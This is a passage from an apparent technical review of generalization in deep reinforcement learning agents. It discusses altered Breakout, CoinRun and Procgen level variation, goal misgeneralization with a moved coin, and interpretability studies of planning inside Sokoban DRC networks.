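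Each agent in the comparison played the same altered game it had trained on, so the results don't show whether such training would help an agent play Breakout after a change it had not seen. An agent that has learned a second Ms. Pac-Man maze may still play badly in a third. The researchers also showed that PPO can learn a version of Breakout in which gravity pulls the ball down, but they again trained and tested it on the same version.

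They did mix versions of a game in one experiment, but for a different purpose. Freeway gives no points until the chicken has crossed the road, and C51, another DQN variant, failed to learn the game in their set-up. When the agent first trained for 7 million steps with the cars stopped, it learned that crossing earns points, and in the remaining 3 million steps it learned to avoid moving cars.

### When noise in training does not help

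*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the idea that variation helps. It compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in the same game without noise, and tested both in the noisy one. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes better indoors, away from the wind. In many of the study's 60 variations on Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise scored higher.

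The researchers wrote small grid versions of the games and listed every possible state. They then altered the probability $p_{i,j}$ that an action in state $i$ leads to state $j$:

$$T_\delta = \frac{|S|\,p_{i,j} + \delta_{i,j}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{i,j}}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta_{i,j}$ is random noise, redrawn before each game, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With noise, the game occasionally jumps to a state that the normal rules don't allow. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. On the two Breakout grids plotted in the main paper, agents trained without noise did consistently better.

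The main results come from the simplest forms of Q-learning and SARSA, which store a separate number for every combination of state and action. What an agent learns in one state therefore doesn't carry over to states it has never visited, however similar they are. Training without noise can help only if the noisy game consists largely of states that the agent has already practised. The study's analysis fits this, since the agents trained without noise tended to do worse where the two groups had explored different states and actions, and as well or better where they had explored mostly the same ones.

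A raised paddle creates states that never occur in ordinary Breakout, so an agent of this kind would have nothing stored for them. The result is a useful warning that random disturbance can slow learning, but it is weak evidence about whether a neural network trained on ten paddle heights can handle an eleventh.

*Bad Habits* (2023) gives a similar warning for agents with neural networks. It tested PPO and DQN in small environments, in situations away from the routes that trained agents usually take. Adding randomness during training improved the results in the Diversion environment but not in Key2Door. Random variation evidently helps only if it produces the situations that expose a bad habit, and it may not produce them.

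### Thousands of levels

The standard evidence on varied training comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to reach a coin in each level, and a program generates the arrangement of platforms, obstacles and enemies. The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank with more training levels, but some of it remained at 16,000.

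In 2020 the same group extended the approach to 16 generated games, called Procgen. Agents trained on small sets of levels again overfit strongly in almost all the games, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also improved play on the training levels.

These results are encouraging for Breakout because the agents learned with PPO, a relative of A3C. The numbers do not transfer directly, though, because a CoinRun level combines many features that can each take many values, while a paddle's height is a single number with a few dozen possible values on an 84-pixel screen. The CoinRun results don't show whether an agent would need only a handful of heights to learn that height does not matter, or would learn each height separately and fail at those in between.

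*Network Randomization* (2019) varied the appearance of levels more systematically by passing the agent's images through an extra convolutional layer whose weights were repeatedly reset at random. Colours and textures changed constantly, so the agent could not depend on them. On CoinRun and in two three-dimensional environments, this significantly reduced the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, while ordinary regularization and standard image augmentation did not. An agent trained this way on Breakout might well ignore green lines in the background, but it would still have seen the paddle in only one row.

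### The coin that stayed at the end

CoinRun also became the best-known example of a gap in varied training levels. The coin is always at the far end of the level, so an agent that has learned to fetch the coin earns the same reward on every training level as one that has learned to run to the end, however many levels there are.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin at test time. The agents often avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. From thousands of levels with varied terrain, they had learned to handle new terrain but not that the coin was the goal. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that generating levels and varying their graphics might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when it was placed randomly in some of the training levels.

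This case closely resembles the raised paddle. An agent could practise on Breakout with thousands of brick layouts, in every colour and at several ball speeds, and still fail when the paddle moves up. The training-variation explanation therefore has to be about a specific feature. It predicts that varying the paddle's height will help with new heights, but gives no reason to expect that varying anything else will. The variation must also affect the reward. In Vicarious' test, the colours of the point-losing bricks hardly affected the reward of an agent with poor aim.

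### Sokoban without a model

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes towards targets but cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Vicarious had argued that deep reinforcement learning tied to particular layouts could not solve new layouts, but it did not test a model-free agent on Sokoban.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 generated levels, each a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes, and kept a separate set for testing. The agents learned from reward alone and were not trained to predict the next screen. They received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and a small penalty for every step.

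Their main network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out as a grid, so that each part of the board has its own set of numbers. Convolutional filters update this memory, which means that the same rule applies everywhere on the grid. The version called DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move:

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

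Here $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board, $s_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous move, and $f_\theta$ is one pass through the layers. The network therefore has time to work on a problem before it acts, and it can carry unfinished work over to the next move.

The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that different agents solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
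|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, which uses a learned model of the game | 21 | 84 |
| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | 5 | 74 |

The third row matters most for the argument about A3C because it tests a plain convolutional network that, like the usual A3C network, ends in fully connected layers. This network has no memory and makes no repeated passes, but when trained on enough levels it solved 92 per cent of puzzles it had never seen. I2A, which simulates possible futures with its learned model, solved fewer. An earlier study had reported 90 per cent for I2A under somewhat different training conditions. Two networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved only 56 and 57 per cent.

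So a model-free agent with a plain network can solve new Sokoban layouts without retraining, but it needs a great deal of practice first. After 20 million steps, a hundred times the number of frames that Vicarious gave A3C, the plain network still failed on three quarters of the test levels.

### How much the network matters

Guez and colleagues also trained agents on smaller sets of 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the levels it had trained on. For DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and makes one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points. Both agents trained on the same levels, so variation in training does not by itself determine how well an agent generalizes. The larger network had the smaller gap, even though it had more capacity to memorise levels.

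Agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels, which resembles the trend in Procgen. The researchers suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to lead the agent gradually to harder ones. Training on a narrow game may therefore also leave an agent less skilled at that game.

The researchers also tested the agents on levels with up to seven boxes, although every training level had four. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 per cent of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 per cent. An earlier study had reported a loss of 34 per cent for I2A. The number of boxes was fixed in training, as paddle height is in Breakout, but the larger network performed almost as well when that number changed.

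This is an exception, though it may be a mild one, to the simple rule that agents fail wherever training did not vary. During any level the number of boxes still to be placed falls from four to none, so the agent had practised with different numbers of boxes left. The filters also treat every part of the board alike, so a fifth box looks locally the same as the other four. Such filters might also respond to a raised paddle as they do to a normal one, but information about its height still reaches the fully connected layers that determine the move.

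The board size also never varied, and those layers accept only a 10 by 10 grid. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) replaced them in a trained DRC(3,3) network with a simple readout that detects signs of the next move at every square and combines them in the same way wherever they occur. They fitted the readout on 3,000 ordinary levels and left the rest of the network unchanged.

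The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 38 of 203 that were larger in only one. These rates are low, but the levels came from a different and evidently harder collection, in which the network solved only 221 of 486 levels of normal size. Some of the largest puzzles it solved had three to four times the area of any board in its training. Much of the agent's skill was therefore not tied to the board it had trained on, and the layers that fixed the board's size had prevented the agent from using that skill on larger boards. Something similar could be true of A3C and the raised paddle, though nobody has tested this.

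### Plans inside the network

Solving new puzzles doesn't prove that an agent plans, because it might have learned many habits that work on most layouts. Guez and colleagues found one hint that their DRC agents did more than this. When trained agents had to wait a few steps before their first move, they solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. The screen did not change during the wait, so a fixed mapping from the current screen to a move would have gained nothing, and the improvement must have come from further computation in the network.

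*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for a plan inside the agent's network. The researchers trained a DRC agent on 250 million steps of Sokoban, then trained linear probes, which are simple programs that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did much better than similar ones that received only the picture of the board, so the network had computed this information itself.

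Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps, these routes became more accurate with each pass through the network. In some examples, the network first laid out an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, the agent still formed plans when the researchers made walls appear or disappear during a level, which never happened in training.

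A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. The researchers therefore changed the activity and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. If $g_{x,y}$ is the network's activity at one square and $w_k$ is the direction that the probe associates with a certain step, such as "push this box right", the change is

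$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They used such additions to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to point the agent towards the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in directions from untrained probes. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

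| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely between probes. The trained probes still did much better in every layer, so the agent's moves depended on its internal plan, at least on these purpose-built levels.

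Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 on standard hard levels, using a more precise way of changing the activity. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted moves 50 steps ahead more than 90 per cent of the time. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked. The agent tended to resist changes that would have pushed a box into a dead end, and it usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped interfering. Changing the agent's own planned path worked in only 7 per cent of cases.

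The researchers also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Training seems to have taught it to use these moves as extra time to plan. Most of the circles come in the first few moves of a level, and the plan improves about 60 per cent faster during them than during other moves. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

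### A partial model in a model-free agent

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced how the network makes its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, high activity at a square generally means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, if a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel becomes active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two.

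To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the researchers erased what each had carried over from the previous pass, leaving only what the network could recompute. Doing this to the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but doing this to a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

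The filters that connect these channels extend the plan. If a "right" channel is active at one square, a filter also activates it at the next square to the right, because pushing a box right moves it there. Other filters extend the plan backwards from the targets. At walls and other obstacles, the network produces negative values that stop the route and then spread back along it, erasing its last few steps so that a different route can form. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

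These filters contain part of a model of the game, since they record how each push changes a box's position. Like Vicarious' schemas, they apply wherever a box is on the board. The DRC's designers built in this property, but the agent learned how to use the filters from reward alone. The researchers found similar filters in four other networks they had trained separately.

Whether this process counts as search is less clear. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares it to a search that runs from the boxes and the targets at once. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense of producing several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They looked for such estimates and found none. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the process, since both groups found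 a representation of future moves that improves with time and guides what the agent does.

The Sokoban agents are counterexamples both to Phoenix's view that deep reinforcement learning agents can never plan and to Vicarious' assumption that a model-free agent develops no predictive model.

### What separates these agents from the 2017 one

None of this shows that A3C had a plan or a model when it played Breakout. The learning rule is the least important difference, since Guez and colleagues found that A3C can also train the DRC effectively, though they mostly used IMPALA.

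The networks differ more. The usual A3C network has no memory and makes one pass through its layers before each move. The version with memory stores only a single list of numbers, and in Sokoban a network with that kind of memory did worse than one with none. A DRC keeps a map of the board and can revise it several times before each move. Still, this sort of planning doesn't require memory, because the probing study also found evidence of planning in a ResNet agent, which has no memory.

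The agents differed most in their training. Vicarious' agents saw 200,000 frames of one Breakout layout, while the Sokoban agents trained on hundreds of thousands of layouts, some for a billion steps or more. The games also reward different skills. A Sokoban agent that pushes boxes without looking ahead soon gets stuck, whereas a Breakout agent can score well by returning the ball without aiming it. Even a DRC might not learn to plan from Breakout, because it would rarely need to.

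Since all these things changed together, the Sokoban results don't show how much each contributed. Guez and colleagues never trained an agent on a single Sokoban layout, the equivalent of what Vicarious did. They did train DRC agents on ordinary Breakout, one of five Atari games they used, but reported no tests on altered versions. Testing such an agent with a raised paddle would show whether the network alone makes a difference. Training a standard A3C network at several paddle heights and testing it at others would show whether variation alone does.
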